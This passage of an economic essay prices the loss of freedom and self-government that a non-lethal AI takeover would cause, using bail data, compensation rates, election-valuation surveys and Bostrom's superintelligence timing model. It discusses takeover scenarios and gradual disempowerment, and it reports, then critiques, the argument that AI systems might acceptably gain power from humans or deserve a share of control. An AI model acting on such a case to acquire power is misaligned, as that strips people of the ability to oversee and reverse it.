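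Yang (2017), in *Toward an Optimal Bail System*, gives another reason why the figure is low. A defendant who expects a prison sentence may get credit for time already served, so paying to stay out before trial may only postpone her time inside. Yang also reports that pretrial detention adds an average of 14 days in custody for defendants whose release could have gone either way, and costs a detained defendant more than $18,000 in lifetime earnings. That is nearly $1,300 for each extra day. A defendant who knew this and could borrow freely would pay far more than $11 a day to avoid jail, even if she placed no value on freedom itself.

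Dividing the bail figure by the value of a year of life gives λ. A VSL of $10 million spread over 40 years gives $250,000 a year. At $11 a day, a year of freedom is worth about $4,060, so λ is 4,060 ÷ 250,000, or 0.016. Prices have risen since the experiment, but even quadrupling the bail figure gives only 0.065. Dividing a poor defendant's payment by an average American's VSL also biases λ downwards. If these defendants would pay only a fifth as much as the average American to reduce their risk of dying, the original bail figure gives a λ of 0.08.

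### Compensation and the cost of slavery

Governments put a price on liberty when they compensate people they have wrongly imprisoned. US federal law allows up to $50,000 for each year in prison and up to $100,000 for each year under a death sentence. Texas pays $80,000 a year plus an annuity. In 2020, Germany set its payment for non-financial harm at €75 a day, or about €27,000 a year. The German figure is especially useful here because it excludes lost earnings, which are compensated separately, but it still covers fear, stigma and time away from family as well as the loss of freedom.

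Dividing the ordinary federal maximum by $250,000 gives a λ of 0.20, and the Texan lump sum gives 0.32 before the annuity. Both are lower than the 0.5 to 0.6 estimated from prisoners' life satisfaction in Hesse. But legislators set this compensation for a small group with little political influence, and nobody asks the prisoners beforehand whether they would accept it. Many would presumably refuse $50,000 to spend a year in prison for something they did not do.

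The UK Home Office has estimated the cost of a more complete loss of autonomy. *The Economic and Social Costs of Modern Slavery* (2018) puts the cost of modern slavery, which includes forced labour, sexual exploitation and domestic servitude, at about £329,000 per victim. Most of this is physical and emotional harm, estimated from lost QALYs, and much of the rest is the victims' lost time and output. In the same year, the Home Office put the cost of a homicide at about £3.2 million. Dividing the slavery figure by the homicide figure gives a λ of 0.10.

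This figure is better read as a minimum for the most brutal kind of coerced takeover than as an estimate. The Home Office priced a period of slavery that ends, whereas a permanent takeover would not end. Because QALYs leave out freedom itself, the figure covers the harm to victims' health and the loss of their time but places no value on one person's power over another's choices. The same method would assign very little cost to the enslavement of Pettit's slave, who is healthy and has his time to himself.

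### Why the figures disagree

| Evidence | What the figure covers | λ |
|---|---|---|
| One month in jail, harm counted once | Everything about a first month in jail | 0.003 |
| Bail in Philadelphia | Release from jail, limited by defendants' cash | 0.016 |
| Control premium, applied to all consumption | Deciding for oneself, with money results held fixed | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| Modern slavery in the UK | Injury, ill health and lost time over one period | 0.10 |
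| US federal compensation | A year of wrongful imprisonment | 0.20 |
| One month in jail, harm repeated for 40 years | Everything about a first month in jail, 480 times over | 1.44 |

Because the top and bottom rows come from the same survey answer, much of the range depends on how harm builds up over decades and whether people adapt to confinement, not on how much people value freedom.

The rest of the variation comes mostly from what else people lose along with their freedom. Yang counts lost earnings, mental strain and the risk of injury or death among the costs of detention, as well as the later effects of a conviction, including stigma that deters employers. Detention can also separate parents from children. As with the prison surveys, a coerced takeover might involve less of this harm, and there would be no stigma if everyone lived under the same rules. House arrest would be a closer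 comparison, and Stevenson and Mayson's method would work for it. Inquest suggests applying the method to surveillance and to alternatives to prison.

On the other hand, the prices from jail, bail and compensation could be too low for a permanent loss, even after an analyst has adjusted for danger and stigma. They come from societies in which somebody can still correct the wrong. A prisoner can appeal, write to a newspaper or hope for a change in the law.

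The figures for jail, compensation and slavery include misery and ill health, so adding any of them to a λ based on life satisfaction would count the same suffering twice. They are better used to check that λ. An analyst could reasonably add only the control premium, because the experiment held people's expected earnings fixed. Adding it would raise the λ of a coerced takeover from, say, 0.55 to between 0.57 and 0.59, though this may still involve a little double counting if people are less satisfied partly because they resent not being able to choose.

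It is not clear that any of these prices applies to a comfortable takeover. The control premium measures the right to choose, and the woman in Lyon still chooses her own friends, books and holidays. She might be willing to pay to be free of the kindly master's power. But the prices from jail and bail mix the loss of living under such power with many other losses, and the study by Neri and Rommeswinkel is only a first step towards measuring it separately.

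## The value of political power and self-government

After a comfortable takeover, the woman in Lyon still runs her private life, but she can no longer help choose who governs her. How much she loses depends on what her vote did for her before. It may have done almost nothing, because she shared power with so many other people, or votes like hers may together have protected her every day, whether or not she cast her own.

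### One eight-billionth of a say

An equal share of humanity's political power is one part in about 8.1 billion, the number of people alive. Suppose that ruling the world alone would be worth a million times as much to someone as her own life, which is surely generous. If the value of power is proportional to its amount, an equal share is worth 0.00012 of her life, which is the λ for losing it. When the analyst counted everyone in the world, the $400 billion safety programme needed a λ of about 0.013 to break even, roughly a hundred times more.

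Most people have less than an equal share of political power. More than a billion people in China cannot vote their government out. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. Even when turnout is high, about a third of eligible Americans do not vote, and they presumably would not pay much to keep their share of power. They do care what governments do to them, but estimates of income, health and life satisfaction already include those effects.

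Some advocates of faster AI development argue that people could lose power to AI without being wronged. AI systems might gain power with human consent, by acquiring legal rights, trading with people and getting hired because they do the work well. The advocates expect this outcome to be good, or at worst neutral, while they condemn a violent seizure of power and consider it unlikely. They compare humanity to the eighteenth-century aristocracy, which could have tried to stop the Industrial Revolution to protect its rank, and whose descendants live far better than it did. In their view, people could live on dividends, state benefits, family support or jobs for which customers prefer a human, and faster medical progress might save billions of lives.

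Part of this case falls outside present-generation accounting, because some of its supporters think AI systems deserve a share of control over the future in their own right, much as our children do. The rest is relevant. An analyst should count the deaths and fear that a lawful transfer would avoid compared with a violent one. If people agreed to a lawful transfer knowing what it involved, their agreement would be evidence that they expected to gain.

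However, people can agree to every step without agreeing to the overall result. Suppose a firm saves $1 million by replacing its managers with an AI system, which also reduces each American's influence over the economy by one cent's worth. The firm goes ahead, although the total loss to 330 million people is $3.3 million. Nobody has broken a law, and everyone who signed a contract gained from it. Many such decisions could produce the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

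Critics also ask what would happen if AI systems lawfully bought up the farmland. Advocates reply that mass destitution would be terrible whoever caused it, but that such a rich economy could easily provide for everyone. It probably could, but people without political power could not ensure that it did. The aristocrats, by contrast, lost influence to other people who lived under the same laws, and many kept their votes, their land and the courts that protected it.

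### Protection that everyone shares

Political power works partly like a sprinkler system in a block of a hundred flats, which protects every tenant fully even though each may own only a hundredth of it. A voter who has never swung an election still benefits, because a government that starts mistreating people like her can lose office. Nearly all of this protection comes from other people's votes, and she would lose it in a takeover. Dividing power by 8.1 billion therefore doesn't measure her loss.

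An analyst can roughly estimate the value of that protection. Suppose a comfortable takeover has a 1% chance each year of turning irreversibly into a coerced one with a λ of 0.5. Someone with 40 years to live has a 33% chance of seeing this happen, and on average she will spend 7.2 of those years under coercion. That is 18% of her remaining life, and multiplying it by 0.5 gives a λ of 0.09.

Now suppose that a human government is just as likely to start treating her badly, but voters always remove it after four years and life returns to normal. She can then expect only 1.5 bad years, which gives a λ of about 0.02. The power to reverse bad treatment is worth the difference, about 0.07. That is nearly 600 times the figure from dividing power equally.

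| Yearly chance that bad treatment begins | Expected bad years out of 40, if nobody can reverse it | Expected bad years, if voters reverse it after four years | λ from losing the power to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.008 |
| 1% | 7.2 | 1.5 | 0.07 |
| 5% | 23.4 | 6.7 | 0.21 |

All these numbers are invented, and the answer depends heavily on the unknown yearly chance that rulers start mistreating people. The table also assumes that this chance is the same for human and AI rulers. Elections should make mistreatment rarer as well as shorter, because rulers who can lose office have a reason to behave. But human governments have a long record of cruelty, and AI systems might be kinder. If the yearly chance were 5% for human governments and 1% for AI systems, the expected years of mistreatment would be nearly equal, at 6.7 and 7.2 respectively. People who already cannot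 remove their government have less of the protection that elections provide to lose.

An analyst who prices the protection this way should not also add the allowance for lost security from the discussion of Kramer's giant, because that would double-count the risk that a comfortable takeover turns coercive.

Evidence from human governments suggests that the protection is real. Amartya Sen observed that no major famine has ever struck a functioning democracy with a free press, and explained this by the incentives of politicians who face voters and newspapers. V-Dem, a research institute that measures democracy around the world, reports that 7% of democracies had negative growth between 1990 and 2009, compared with 28% of autocracies. *Democracy in Decline* (2025) finds that democratic breakdowns between 1999 and 2023 had an economic cost. Democracies also seem better at preventing early death,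 though not child malnutrition.

Countries differ in many ways besides how they choose their rulers, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of elections. They are also weak evidence of how AI systems would behave, because an AI ruler would not need to hoard food for an army or pay off rivals. The famine example is still relevant to a takeover because it concerns what happens when rulers have no reason to notice that people are suffering.

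### Why small values add up, and when they don't

Economists call self-government a public good because one citizen's benefit from it doesn't reduce another's, and nobody can stop a fellow citizen from benefiting. Its value is therefore the sum of what everyone would pay for it. Even a λ of 0.00012, multiplied by 8.1 billion people, comes to about a million statistical lives, or about $3.8 trillion at the global average VSL.

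Adding up the value across everyone still does not justify a $400 billion safety programme. The cost-benefit formula already multiplies by the number of people affected, and cutting the risk of losing $3.8 trillion by 0.1 percentage points is worth only $3.8 billion, enough for a modest research budget. To justify the larger programme, each person has to value self-government at much more than an equal share of world power.

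The idea of a public good is more useful for interpreting what people do. Someone who never votes or campaigns may value self-government highly but know that her own effort would make no difference, just as someone who wants clean air may still drive to work. Low turnout is therefore poor evidence that people would not mind losing their votes. Lawful transfers of power to AI, one contract at a time, are also poor evidence that people would not mind losing control, because a customer who refuses an AI service loses all of its benefit and preserves almost none of humanity's control.

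A voter's small chance of deciding an election is also worth more to her if she cares about other people. Suppose the better candidate would make each of 300 million Americans $100 better off. The total is $30 billion, and a 1 in 60 million chance of producing it is worth $500. In a larger population, each vote is less likely to decide the result, but the result affects more people. An analyst cannot add this $500 to λ, because the analysis already counts the other Americans' gains as benefits to them. The calculation does explain why people may sensibly care about a tiny share of power.

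### What people would take to live without elections

Researchers can estimate the value of elections directly by asking people to choose between whole societies, so that respondents don't have to consider whether their own vote matters. Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023), in *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*, did this with about 2,000 people in each of Brazil, France and the United States. Each respondent saw seven pairs of imaginary societies and rated every society from 0 to 10. The societies varied randomly in the respondent's own income, average income, inequality, public health care, whether people chose the national government in free elections, and whether effort or connections mattered more for getting ahead.

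Because the features varied at random, the researchers could work out how much each one changed the ratings. Dividing the effect of free elections by the effect of extra personal income gives the additional income that would make the average respondent indifferent to losing free elections. This was 168% of average national income in Brazil, 219% in the United States and 236% in France, so the income of someone earning the average would have to roughly triple.

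However, the respondents never considered such an offer. They saw incomes only between 0.8 and 1.25 times the national average, and the estimate extrapolates linearly far beyond that range. They may also have paid little attention to small differences in income, which would inflate the estimated monetary value of everything else.

*The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World* (Adsera, Arenas and Boix, 2026), which has not yet been peer reviewed, reports a larger survey of eight countries, with about 2,000 people in most of them. The survey offered a much wider range of incomes and added safety from crime to the list of features. The median American price fell to 119% of average income, about half the earlier figure. The change in design probably explains much of the fall, which suggests that such prices depend heavily on how the questions are set up.

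λ is this price divided by the value of a year of life, which was 4.5 times a year's consumption in the earlier calculations. If giving up elections is as bad as losing 119% of a year's income every year, λ is 1.19 ÷ 4.5, or about 0.26.

| Country | Median price of free elections (% of average income) | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 170 | 0.38 |
| United States | 119 | 0.26 |
| Mexico | 90 | 0.20 |
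| South Africa | 80 | 0.18 |
| Philippines | 67 | 0.15 |
| India (cities) | 46 | 0.10 |
| Singapore | 41 | 0.09 |
| China (cities) | 27 | 0.06 |

The conversion assumes that people consume all their income and applies an American ratio between the value of life and consumption to every country. Even so, all eight values are well above 0.013, and those for Argentina, the United States, Mexico, South Africa and the Philippines exceed 0.12, the level at which the programme broke even for Americans alone.

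The higher values are hard to believe. An American λ of 0.26 is larger than the 0.20 implied by federal compensation for wrongful imprisonment, and the 2023 price would give 0.49, close to the estimate from prisoners' life satisfaction in Hesse. Well over a billion people live without free elections, and most of their lives are plainly nothing like prison. An American who valued elections as much as the survey implies would give up more than half her income to keep them, under the utility function used earlier for an η of 2. People may well value elections that much in principle and still refuse to give up the income.

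Migration also suggests lower prices for political rights. Close to nine in ten residents of the United Arab Emirates are foreigners, who have no say in its government, and many moved there for better pay. But they know they can go home, and many can still vote there, so their choices reflect the price of giving up political rights for a few years rather than permanently.

The surveys help show whether wealth could make up for lost control in a comfortable takeover. Adsera and colleagues found that free elections changed people's choices by about the same amount whether the imaginary society gave them a high or a low income. Extra money affected their choices less at high incomes, so free elections were worth much more in money there. As an AI-run economy made everyone richer, it would therefore take more and more money to get people to consent to losing control.

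At an η of 2, no amount of wealth would compensate the median American in the 2026 survey. At the British government's value of 1.3, compensation would require about 4.4 times today's consumption. Adserà and colleagues reached a similar result in the 2023 study. They calculated that a majority would prefer a society without elections only if incomes rose by about 400% in Brazil and France and about 500% in the United States. Those increases are huge by normal standards, but at the 30% annual growth that Growiec and Prettner assume for an AI economy, incomes would rise by 400% in a little over six years.

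Averages also hide disagreement. When two societies were otherwise identical, about three-quarters of respondents in the 2023 study favoured the democratic one, and about a fifth were weakly opposed to democracy. Some people would therefore have a negative λ for this part of the loss. In the 2026 study, the respondent's country accounted for 54% of the explained variation in how people valued elections, compared with about 30% each for income and safety. A single worldwide λ for political power would misrepresent most people.

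It is also unclear how much of the price reflects a wish for self-government as such. Respondents who read that a society had no free elections may have also pictured secret police, corruption or a war that nobody voted for. Adserà and colleagues think respondents' assumptions about the other features in their survey had little effect, but repression was not one of those features. The price probably includes much of the value of the protection described above, so adding the two together would double-count it. Every society in these surveys also had human rulers, whom a revolt or a reform might one day remove.

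### More or less self-government within a democracy

Some evidence comes from places where people keep free elections but gain or lose some control. In the 2013 Scottish Social Attitudes survey, a year before the independence referendum, about half of respondents said they would support independence if it made them £500 a year better off, but only about one in seven would if it made them £500 a year worse off. At least a third therefore changed their answer over a difference of £1,000 a year. At the time, £500 was around 2% of a typical full-time annual wage.

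This seems to fit the view that a share of power is worth very little. Scotland has about a twelfth of Britain's population, so independence would have made each Scottish voter's share in choosing the top level of government about twelve times larger. Few people would have paid £500 a year for that.

But Scots would have had free elections with or without independence. They could already vote out governments in Edinburgh and in London, and many opposed independence because they felt British, not because they wanted less say. A loss of 2% of income gives a λ of about 0.004, which is a reasonable value for changing the size of one's electorate but a poor guide to the loss from having no electorate at all. Respondents may also have taken the small sums as a sign of whether independence would be good or bad for the economy as a whole.

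Switzerland's 26 cantons have wide powers and give citizens different rights to propose laws and to challenge laws or public spending in a referendum. In *Happiness, Economy and Institutions*, Frey and Stutzer (2000) scored these rights from 1 to 6 and compared them with the life satisfaction of more than 6,000 residents in 1992. They controlled for age, income, employment, education, family, and the size and type of community.

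Residents of cantons with stronger direct democracy were more satisfied. Frey and Stutzer suggested that this was because governments under closer supervision do more of what citizens want, and because people value taking part regardless of the result. If they were right about the second reason, self-government would make people more satisfied even when it changes no decision.

Later research has not supported the finding. *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited* (Sousa-Poza, Dorn and colleagues, 2008) used new data from a Swiss household survey. After controlling for religion and language, it found no robust link between direct democracy and life satisfaction, either overall or within any language group. Direct democracy tends to be weaker in French-speaking cantons, so the earlier finding may reflect a cultural difference. *Does Satisfaction with Democracy Really Increase Happiness?*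 (Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter, 2012) compared the same 26 cantons with a different statistical method and also found very little evidence of a robust link.

On the Swiss evidence, therefore, an analyst should not add anything to λ for the satisfaction of taking part. But this evidence does not show that people would be equally satisfied with no political power at all. Even the canton with the fewest referendums has elected politicians, independent courts and a free press, so the studies can detect only the effect of giving somewhat more control to people who already have a great deal.

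The Scottish and Swiss evidence is easier to reconcile with the high value people place on free elections if most of that value comes from being able to remove bad rulers at all. People who already have this ability may lose little from a larger electorate or fewer referendums. This would also explain why the argument from equal shares gives such a low value, because it assumes that equal fractions of power are always worth the same.

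### Autonomy against lives in Ukraine

Researchers asked Ukrainians living through a real war to weigh political power against deaths, rather than against money as in the surveys of imaginary societies. Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon surveyed 1,160 Ukrainians in July 2022, five months after Russia's full-scale invasion, for *At any cost* (2024). They surveyed 2,580 people between December 2024 and January 2025 for *Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?* (2026).

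Respondents chose between pairs of strategies for continuing the war. The strategies differed in how many soldiers and civilians would die, the risk of a Russian nuclear strike, how much territory Ukraine would give up, and whether it would end up fully independent, neutral or with a government under Russian control. Half of the people in the later survey saw much higher death tolls and nuclear risks, with up to 160,000 military deaths in a year and a 45% risk of a nuclear strike.

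If a strategy led to a Russian-controlled government, respondents were 36 percentage points less likely to choose it in 2022 and about 31 points less likely in the later survey. When the other strategy avoided such a government, 79% chose it in 2022 and 76% to 77% did later, whatever the stated costs. Higher costs changed choices by less than 6 points when the strategies also differed in territory or independence, but respondents did try to save lives when both strategies led to the same political outcome.

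Dill and colleagues conclude that most Ukrainians reject Russian control categorically, without weighing the consequences of resisting it. But in the harsher version of the survey, the highest and lowest death tolls differed by only 138,000 people, or about 0.4% of a population of roughly 35 million. Accepting that many extra deaths to avoid a permanent loss of self-rule shows only that λ is above about 0.004. If respondents imagined a nuclear strike that would kill one Ukrainian in ten, the additional 40-point risk of a strike would raise this minimum to about 0.044. The true value could be far higher, but the survey did not include losses large enough to reveal it.

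The political outcome was also much worse than losing a vote. Ukrainians had good reason to expect a Russian-controlled government to imprison or kill its opponents and suppress the Ukrainian language, and they were resisting an invader who had already killed their neighbours. Ethnic Russians in the sample objected less, which suggests national identity accounts for some of the resistance. The people most affected by the war were more willing to make concessions, although they were no more sensitive to the stated harms.

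Ukraine was also governed from Moscow until 1991, when more than 90% of voters backed independence in a referendum. Some respondents may have hoped that any new period of Russian control would end too, while others may have rejected it more firmly because they knew what it was like. The survey cannot separate these effects, and neither has a clear counterpart in a permanent AI takeover, which nobody has experienced.

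### Better red than dead?

Philosophers argued about survival without self-rule during the Cold War, when many feared having to choose between nuclear war and world communism. In 1958, Bertrand Russell and the American philosopher Sidney Hook debated it in the *New Leader*, a magazine of the anti-communist left. Russell wanted both sides to disarm under international controls. If the Soviet Union refused, he thought the West should disarm alone, even if this led to communist rule worldwide. He expected such rule to be dreadful, but reasoned that tyrannies had softened or fallen before, whereas a nuclear war might leave nobody alive to recover.

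Hook replied that survival was not worth every sacrifice, and that people who thought it was would betray anything to stay alive. He also made the practical argument that if the West announced it would never fight, it would invite the demands it feared, while a credible willingness to fight made both war and surrender less likely.

The slogan "better dead than red" implies a λ above 1, but a much lower λ is enough to support Hook's policy. Suppose surrender is certain to bring communist rule, while resistance preserves freedom unless it leads to a war that kills everyone. Resistance then has the lower expected loss if the chance of such a war is less than λ. Someone who thought communist rule was 30% as bad as death could support resistance if that chance was below 30%. Two people who agree about how bad tyranny is could therefore disagree about policy because one thinks war is much more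 likely.

Russell's case is weaker for a permanent AI takeover valued in present-generation terms, for two reasons. First, humanity's survival counts only through the lives of people now living, so extinction is less bad relative to tyranny than Russell thought. Second, people cannot wait for the rulers to soften or fall, which matters a great deal in practice because Russell was right about how long Soviet power would last. A Pole who was 30 in 1958 was 61 when Poland held partly free elections in June 1989, and could help vote the communists out of government.

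Hook's case does not fully apply here either. The regime he feared had run labour camps and shot its opponents, so his argument applies best to a coerced takeover. It is much less persuasive in Lyon, where the rulers provide good medicine and leave people alone. His practical argument depends on an opponent that threats can deter, which AI systems might be before a takeover but would not be afterwards. The remaining disagreement is about how much of a life's value survives when rule by other people, or by a machine, replaces self-government. Russell thought enough survived to be worth saving, but he did not have to decide whether he would think the same if such rule were going to last for the rest of everyone's life.

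## Permanence, longer lives and the choice of baseline

The average person alive today has about 40 years left to live, and hardly anyone in the present generation would see the end of a takeover that lasted a century. In present-generation accounting, such a takeover would therefore do almost as much harm as a permanent one. Permanence matters far more when later generations are counted. If the population stayed at 8.1 billion for the next 10,000 years, counting everyone who lived in that time would multiply the loss by 250.

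Discounting makes permanence matter even less. At the 1.5% annual rate that HM Treasury uses for life and health, a takeover sure to end after 20 years would be 57% as bad as a permanent one for someone with 40 years left, assuming each year without control is equally bad before discounting.

But permanence also takes away people's chance to undo a mistake and affects things they care about that will outlast them. The 40-year figure could be wrong if AI greatly lengthened people's lives.

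### The chance to change course

Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value." In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out a version of the idea for irreversible decisions, such as developing a wilderness that later information may show was worth more untouched.

Suppose a country is deciding whether to let AI systems govern it. On a scale where life under human government scores 100 and death scores 0, life under AI government has an 80% chance of scoring 110 and a 20% chance of scoring 70. People will find out which after ten years, and they have 40 years to live.

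| Policy | First 10 years | Next 30 years | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep human government throughout | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Hand over for good | 102 | 102 | 102 |
| Hand over, but keep the power to reverse it | 102 | 108 | 106.5 |
| Run trials for ten years, then decide | 100 | 108 | 106 |
| Wait ten years, learn nothing, hand over for good | 100 | 102 | 101.5 |

A permanent handover beats permanent human government by 2 points. If people can reverse the handover, they return to 100 in the bad case instead of staying at 70. This raises the expected score for the last 30 years to 108. Being able to reverse the handover is worth 4.5 points on average. Even delaying the handover is better than making it permanent now, if people learn something while they wait.

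The sign of λ also depends on the baseline. A permanent handover has a λ of −0.02 compared with human government that never changes, and about 0.04 compared with a handover that people could reverse.

Option value is smaller when only living people count, because they have to get the information while they can still use it. If people needed 30 years to find out how good AI government was, the power to reverse it would be worth only 1.5 points. It would be worth nothing if AI systems could hide bad results or make people content with them. If an analysis already includes a value for voters' power to remove rulers who mistreat them, adding the full option value would partly double-count the ability to reverse a bad result.

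### Hopes for what comes after

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live out a normal life, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. Although the asteroid would not shorten their own lives, Scheffler expects that they would be horrified and would lose interest in much of what they do, such as looking for a cure for cancer or reforming an institution.

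In a second version, borrowed from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, everyone lives to the usual age but no more children are born. Scheffler thinks people would still lose heart, which suggests that many present activities are worthwhile partly because other people will come later.

There would still be future generations after a non-lethal takeover, so the argument applies only in part. The woman in Lyon can teach her daughter the violin and expect her daughter to teach someone else. Only activities that need humans to stay in charge lose their point, such as campaigning for a fairer pension law or building up a political party. Some other losses would happen even if humans kept control. If an AI system finishes a chemist's life's work in an afternoon, the chemist loses just as much whether or not humans control the system.

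Present-generation accounting can include these hopes because the people who hold them are alive now, but how much it includes depends on the measure. Life satisfaction reflects only the gloom a person feels while she is alive. Willingness to pay also includes what she would pay to protect grandchildren she will never meet, although economists disagree about whether to count payments people make out of moral commitment.

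Adding her concern for children already alive would double-count their own losses, but adding her concern for people not yet born would not. If, to take an invented figure, she would give up 10% of her consumption for life so that unborn grandchildren could govern themselves, the utility function used earlier, with an η of 2, gives an extra λ of about 0.025. That alone is nearly twice the 0.013 at which the $400 billion programme broke even worldwide.

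### Bostrom's bet on much longer lives

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, should arrive if only its effects on people alive today count. About 170,000 people die every day, and he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise kill the patient.

The simplest version of the model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people live another 40 years on average, roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus a median age of just over 30. If the launch succeeds, medicine holds everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that risk, people live about 1,400 more years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007). If the launch fails, everyone dies at once.

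With a probability x of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. Bostrom then gives each year a positive quality weight, q₀ without superintelligence and q₁ with it. The condition becomes

x < 1 − (q₀ × 40) ÷ (q₁ × 1,400).

If life after the launch is twice as good as life now, the threshold rises to 98.6%. The extra centuries raise the threshold much more than the extra quality does. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33% at today's quality of life and 67% at twice today's quality.

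Later versions let people wait while safety research lowers the risk. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of research prevents more expected harm than that year's ordinary deaths and delayed benefits cause. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. With a 3% discount rate, it is 2.6 years, because distant centuries count for less.

One version adds safety tests, so that people launch sooner if the results are good and wait if they are bad. This flexibility again has option value, but only until the launch. The tests also check for signs of catastrophe, not for signs that people would later want control back.

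Bostrom sums up the results as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", by which he means moving quickly towards the capability and then perhaps pausing before full deployment. He adds that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### When nobody dies

The probability of doom in this model covers only deaths. Bostrom defines it as the probability that AI causes human extinction, and says in a footnote that it could more generally be the expected fraction of people who die at launch. A takeover that kills nobody therefore does not raise this probability, and the model can count it as a harm only through a lower q₁.

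Bostrom accepts the implication, writing that the highest tolerable probability of misaligned superintelligence (one with the wrong goals) is "plausibly as high as 100%" because it might not kill everyone. If a takeover were certain and killed half of all people, which is Redwood Research's guess, and the rest received their 1,400 years, average life expectancy would still be 700 years, far above 40.

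The model has no separate branch for people who survive a takeover, but an analyst can add one. If AI rulers keep everyone healthy for 1,400 years, such a life is worth more than 40 years at today's quality of life, provided its quality is above 40 ÷ 1,400, or about 3%, of today's level. Discounting raises this threshold. At a yearly discount rate ρ, an average life of L years counts as 1 ÷ (1/L + ρ) discounted years. With a 3% discount rate, 40 years count as 18.2 and 1,400 years as 32.6, so the threshold rises to 56% of today's quality.

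| Discount rate | Lowest quality at which 1,400 years under AI rule beat life today | The same for 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 67% |
| 1.5% | 39% | 79% |
| 3% | 56% | 85% |
| 5% | 68% | 89% |

The 3% figure is hard to accept. The philosopher Roger Crisp imagines a choice between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and the life of an oyster that feels only mild pleasure but lives as long as you like. If quality is added up over time, a long enough oyster life must have the higher total, yet most people would still choose Haydn. Without discounting, the prisoners in Hesse, whose life satisfaction implied a quality of about 0.4 to 0.5, would also have a far higher total than a free person today if they served 1,400 years, but they would not with a 3% discount rate.

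Bostrom also tries a version in which additional quality-adjusted years count for less and less. This makes people more cautious about gambling with death but leaves the table unchanged, because someone choosing between two certain outcomes will still prefer the larger total.

The branch also assumes that AI rulers would share the medicine. A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asks why everyone should expect a longer life rather than, say, only billionaires. However, if a comfortable takeover has a quality of 0.9 and people who get no treatment live the usual 40 more years, even a 14% chance that everyone gets the treatment would make the takeover better than life today at a 3% discount rate.

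A longer life also gives a comfortable takeover more time to turn coercive. If the yearly chance of this is 0.1%, someone with 40 years left has about a 4% chance of seeing it happen, compared with 58% for someone with an average of 1,400 years left. If quality of life then falls permanently from 0.9 to 0.45, the longer-lived person's expected average over her remaining years is about 0.64. At a 3% discount rate the danger barely affects the total, because most of it lies centuries ahead. People who lived that long might regret having discounted it.

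Other commenters discuss lives worse than death. One objects that Bostrom leaves out "inescapable servitude", in which AI obeys a few powerful people who rule everyone else forever. Another guesses that he put such outcomes among the "arcane" matters he sets aside, such as aliens and the possibility that the world is a simulation. A third replies that fates worse than death happen every day.

The same gap affects the coerced takeover, because the model's quality weights are always positive. If failure meant 1,400 years at a quality of −0.5 instead of death, the tolerable risk would fall from 97% to 65%, or from 44% to 29% with a 3% discount rate.

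### Which comparison suits which decision

Whether a comfortable takeover is a gain or a loss depends on the alternative. Suppose AI under human control would give people 1,400 years at today's quality. The comfortable takeover gives the same years at 0.9 and the coerced takeover at 0.45, while the poor takeover leaves people 30 years at 0.7. These weights are only illustrative. At a 3% discount rate, they give:

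| Takeover | λ against life without superintelligence | λ against AI under human control |
|---|---|---|
| Comfortable | −0.61 | 0.10 |
| Poor | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Coerced | 0.19 | 0.55 |

Regulators normally compare the world with a measure to the world without it, so the right baseline depends on what the measure would change. A government considering a permanent ban on superintelligence is choosing between life without the technology and everything that might follow from building it. The government should use the middle column for the takeovers and also count the good outcomes the ban would prevent.

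The right-hand column applies when a government funds safety research that does not delay AI, because if the research works, people get AI under human control instead of a takeover. The $400 billion programme and Jones's spending model are closer to this case. Someone who agrees with Growiec and Prettner that human decision-makers would hold the economy back might expect smaller benefits from AI under human control. That would lower the values in this column and could make λ for a comfortable takeover negative.

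A delay involves both comparisons, because it prolongs life as it is now and may change what comes next. Suppose a launch today has a 30% chance of ending in takeover and a 70% chance of ending in AI under human control. Waiting a year means more deaths and later benefits. At a 3% discount rate, if takeover would kill everyone, the wait is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of takeover by at least 0.8 percentage points. The required reduction is 2 to 3 points for a poor or coerced takeover and about 23 points for a comfortable one. On these numbers, the prospect of a comfortable takeover could justify spending on research but would hardly ever justify a pause.

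Today's VSL reflects what people spend on safety when they expect to live roughly 40 years, not 1,400, so an analyst cannot simply multiply the right-hand column by it. In the comfortable case, a person loses a tenth of 32.6 discounted years, or 3.3. This is 18% of the 18.2 she would lose by dying today, so the weight on a $10 million VSL is 0.18, not 0.10. That is above the 0.12 at which the programme broke even for Americans alone. If additional years count for less, as in Bostrom's main estimate of diminishing returns, the weight falls to just under 0.12. It falls further for anyone who doubts that AI would let her live for centuries.

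The baseline of life without superintelligence could also change. One critic in the forum discussion calls Bostrom's framing a false dichotomy, because less autonomous AI might also deliver large medical advances. At a 3% discount rate, if ordinary research extended remaining life from 40 years to 100, life under AI rule would need a quality of 77% instead of 56% to be better. If ordinary research produced the full 1,400 years, a takeover that lowered the quality of life could not be better.

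Bostrom's paper allows for this. He calculates that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, they could spend 50 years on safety work and face the same risk of death as they now would by waiting less than ten years. But he treats this as a variation on the model and doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. He also appears to have replied in the discussion that if people became safe both individually and collectively, the interests of the living would favour a much slower pace. How urgently living people need superintelligence therefore depends partly on how soon medicine could improve without it.

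Bostrom said he chose 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily", to show that life expectancy can rise even at high levels of AI risk. Discounting future years reduces the effect of this choice. At a 3% discount rate, an endless life counts as 33.3 years, and the quality threshold falls only from 56% to 55%.

### What people want besides a long life

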